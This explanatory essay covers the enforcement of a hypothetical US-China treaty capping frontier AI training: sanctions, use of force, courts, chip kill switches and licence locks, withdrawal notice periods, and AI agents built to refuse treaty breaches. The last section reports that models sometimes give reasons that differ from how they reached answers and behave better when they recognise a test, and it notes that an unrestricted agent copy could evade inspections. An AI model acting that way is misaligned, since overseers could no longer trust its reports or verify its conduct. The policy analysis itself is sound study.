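Penalties would have to affect the state as well as the Laboratory. The drafts let the treaty authority refuse transfers of AI chips, so the parties could cut off new supplies. This would work slowly, because existing chips last for several years, and at present it would hurt China more than the United States. China can put pressure on American industry in other ways, such as by restricting rare earth exports, as it did in 2025.

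Suspending the Laboratory would be a much harsher penalty than suspending one of five private companies, because it would stop all of the country's lawful frontier work. The threat might discourage a breach, but a government that had already committed one would have more reason to defy the suspension.

### Protective actions

Both drafts would let a party use force if milder measures failed or there was no time for them. The party would need credible evidence that someone was developing superintelligence in breach of the limits. The drafts presume that unauthorised runs aim at superintelligence, so China would not have to prove what the Nevada run was for. It could hack the project, seize its chips or bomb the building.

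The force would have to be necessary and proportionate, and China could not use it to take territory or change the American government. China would publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. The other parties, including the United States, would promise not to retaliate against an action that followed these rules. The council would review the attack afterwards.

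Scher and colleagues argue that similar agreements already depend on an unspoken threat of force, and that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent and harder to abuse. They point to Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges and was reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, and to the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They also cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed inspectors.

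But Iran and Iraq had no nuclear weapons, whereas the United States, China and Russia do. A president whose country was under attack might not feel bound by an earlier promise not to retaliate. The legal basis for an attack is also doubtful. The United Nations Charter, which overrides other treaties, allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many states deny that this permits an attack on a threat that is still developing, such as a training run.

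The evidence might also be wrong. Suppose that there is a 5 per cent chance that the Laboratory has a secret run, and that intelligence agencies would raise an alarm 90 per cent of the time if it did and 5 per cent of the time if it did not. After an alarm, the chance of a real breach would be

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 49 per cent.

With these invented figures, a government that attacked after every alarm would hit an innocent site about half the time. Inspectors could prevent most of those mistakes if they entered the site before the government attacked.

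### Courts, suspension and the threat of sabotage

The parties could agree in advance to let the International Court of Justice settle disputes. The court can act quickly. In March 2022 it ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, 18 days after Ukraine applied, but Russia ignored the order. In 1986 the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the court's judgment for Nicaragua, and in 2016 China rejected a tribunal's ruling on the South China Sea. A ruling about the Nevada building might persuade hesitant countries to join sanctions, but it probably would not stop the run.

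Under the Vienna Convention, if one state commits a serious breach of a two-party treaty, the other may suspend all or part of it without a court ruling. But if the United States trained a model above its ceiling and China responded by suspending its own ceiling, there would be two unrestricted projects instead of one. China would do better to begin by withholding chips, technical help and trade, while keeping its ceiling and the inspections in place as long as possible. It could later announce that it would train one model as large as the illegal American one. Training it would remove much of the American advantage but would also create a second dangerous model.

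Deterrence through sabotage would not depend on a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state seeking dominance through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Rivals might begin with cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres.

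This threat requires no votes or trust, but it works only while the project is easy to find and damage. Bombs cannot destroy an algorithm that people remember or a model with copies elsewhere. A cyberattack on a data centre's power supply might also look like the start of a war. Scher and colleagues want chips kept at fewer sites, partly because those sites would be easier to disable. A national developer would concentrate the chips further, which should strengthen deterrence but, in a crisis, might tempt either side to destroy the other's whole frontier programme in one early attack.

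Between nuclear powers, staged suspension seems the most usable of the three, because a government can impose it alone, increase it gradually and reverse it if the alarm proves false. But it only punishes a breach and does not physically stop it.

### Shared control over chips

The parties could stop a run without attacking anything if they had built the means in advance. In notes to their draft, Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's large chip clusters, so that either side could permanently shut down the other's chips. Every new chip could also contain a lock that needs regular approval from several countries. Or the parties could keep important chips in a third country, which could confiscate them if the owner left the treaty.

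The draft requires none of these methods. It allows remote controls that would let the council disable chips when nobody could verify how their owner was using them, but the United States could veto the use of these controls on its own chips.

A lock has one clear advantage over a kill switch, because a guilty government might block the shutdown signal, whereas a locked chip stops by itself when its licence runs out. With 30-day licences, China could halt the five-month run within a month by refusing to renew the Nevada chips' licences. A smaller run might still finish before the licences expired. The 10²⁴ FLOP run in the earlier example took 29 days on 1,000 chips, so the parties would need shorter licences to stop runs of that size.

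Nobody has yet built locks that states could rely on. Scher and colleagues expect current monitoring technology to have security flaws that chip owners could exploit. Old chips would keep working without locks even after better ones reached the market. The parties would also have to protect the shared keys from thieves, who could otherwise shut down both countries' data centres.

A national developer could make shared control easier to accept, because the parties could fit locks only to the chips the Laboratory used for training, and not to those serving hospitals, banks and other customers. A mistaken shutdown would then delay research without interrupting public services. But the Laboratory might secretly train on the unlocked chips.

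### How the limits should end

Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that states have no shared shutdown controls and that major powers comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke asks when an agreement that caps training compute should relax its limits, and how a dissatisfied state should be able to leave. He surveyed earlier treaties and found none that defined what the parties had to achieve before the treaty ended. Most only specified how a single state could withdraw.

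| Treaty | Notice for withdrawal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 and again in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 3 months | Nobody has left |
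| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985, and Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 1 year | Nobody has left |
| START, 1991 | 6 months | It expired in 2009 |
| Paris climate agreement, 2015 | 1 year | The United States has left twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 1 year | Nobody has left |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its text says three.)

Finke uses four criteria to judge possible conditions for relaxing the limits. A condition should be accurate, meaning that the parties can meet it only when the danger has fallen. They should be able to verify it, it should leave them enough sovereignty, and it should have some precedent. Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty.

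A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedent, but the danger may not have fallen by the time it expires. A period without AI accidents is weak evidence that more powerful models would be safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident. Finke rates only progress in safety research and society's readiness as highly accurate, but even that is hard to turn into a test. In one company's trial, people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and nobody got answers to all ten test questions. When the company opened the challenge to the public, several people got answers to all ten within five days. If the treaty had used the first trial as its condition, the parties would have raised the ceiling too early.

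Finke therefore recommends limits that last five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society, and the parties would have to agree to them. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the limits by two years or end the agreement. The proposal is modelled on the ozone convention, whose members first promised research and agreed to binding cuts two years later, but the AI limits would apply from the start.

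If the limits expire when the parties fail to agree, a government that wants to resume the race only has to reject every proposal. The Laboratory could spend the fifth year preparing a huge training run for the day after expiry. If the limits stayed in force until the parties agreed to change them, governments would have less reason to stall, but some states might refuse to join on those terms.

### Testing the four-month notice period

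Finke would also let a state withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. This period is meant to let the parties leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the ceiling and starts building a data centre. Finke assumes that such a run needs roughly one large American data centre. The fastest plan for a one-gigawatt site takes 12 months, but developers have completed one frontier data centre in about four. A state that gives notice when construction begins would therefore be free of the agreement by the time the data centre is ready.

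Finke notes that the calculation would change if states could monitor or prevent the outsider's build-up, or if construction became faster. Better algorithms would also reduce how much the outsider needs to build. The table shows how far the compute needed for a given model would fall during the notice period. Its last row assumes that AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress at the sixfold rate into one.

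| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fall during 4 months | Fall during 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 3 times |
| 6 times | 1.8 times | 6 times |
| 36 times | 3.3 times | 36 times |

At the fastest rate, an outsider that needed 100,000 chips when a party gave notice would need about 30,000 four months later. It might rent them in existing buildings and avoid construction. Kaplan's figures for the Claude models suggest that an outsider may not need a gigawatt site even now. A party worried about being overtaken may already consider four months too long.

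The notice period may be too short for the states that remain in the treaty. If the United States left, the Laboratory would already have its chips and could start a forbidden run on the day the withdrawal took effect. With 100,000 chips, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 290 days. After a year of progress that cut the compute needed to a sixth, the Laboratory could reach the same capability in 48 days. China would have four months' warning before the run started and about seven more weeks before it finished.

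No notice period can satisfy both needs. It would be better to let the council quickly raise the ceiling by the same amount for every party if an outsider came close to it, so that no party had to leave to keep up. Withdrawal could then require longer notice.

*If Anyone Builds It* and Scher and colleagues propose a 12-month notice period for withdrawal. During that time, the departing state would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. It could still face protective actions after it left. A government leaving in order to race would be unlikely to give up its chips first, so these terms would mainly serve as a warning of how others might respond.

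Finke would prefer a treaty with no withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI. However, leaving out the clause would not rule out withdrawal. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may sometimes leave a treaty after a fundamental change that nobody foresaw, and Finke thinks an outsider getting close to the frontier might qualify.

An AI treaty should require a state that suspends its withdrawal and later resumes it to serve the full notice period again. North Korea suspended its first withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, one day before it was due to take effect. In 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, on the grounds that it had already served the rest of the notice period.

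### AI agents that refuse an unlawful order

A government that orders a breach needs people to carry it out, and some of them might refuse or talk. In the earlier example, there was an 87 per cent chance that at least one of a secret project's 200 staff would report it within a year. If AI agents replaced all but 20 of them, the chance would fall to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that agents loyal only to their government would have fewer scruples than people and less fear of punishment.

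The paper proposes that states build agents that generally obey instructions but refuse any that would breach a designated treaty. If the Laboratory's director told such an agent to start the Nevada run, it would look for the relevant rule, consider what it might mean, and consult any rulings by the treaty's tribunal. It would then estimate the chance of a breach and refuse if that chance exceeded an agreed limit.

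AI models are already fairly good at legal argument. In an experiment at the 2025 Jessup moot court, an international law competition, judges gave AI-written submissions average to superior scores without knowing that AI had written them. A numerical ceiling should also be easier to apply than most treaty language. But a director could divide the Nevada run among many agents, each of which might conclude that its own part was lawful and attribute the breach to the others. An agent could also favour its own government whenever the wording was unclear.

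Other states also cannot simply trust an agent's written reasoning. Models sometimes give reasons that differ from how they reached their answer, and some behave better when they recognise a test. *Treaty-Following AI* considers today's agents too unreliable for the scheme, though it suggests that states might accept agents whose decisions were consistently right even if nobody fully understood their reasoning.

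The hardest problem is proving that a state uses the agents it has shown to others. Inspectors could test an approved model, record a digital fingerprint of its parameters, and check that the Laboratory's computers were running the same version, but they would have to repeat this with every update. The paper also suggests connecting all the agents to a certified server that would audit their legal decisions at random. These checks would not detect a second version that lacked the restriction and ran on undeclared chips in Nevada, so China would still have to find the building that housed them.
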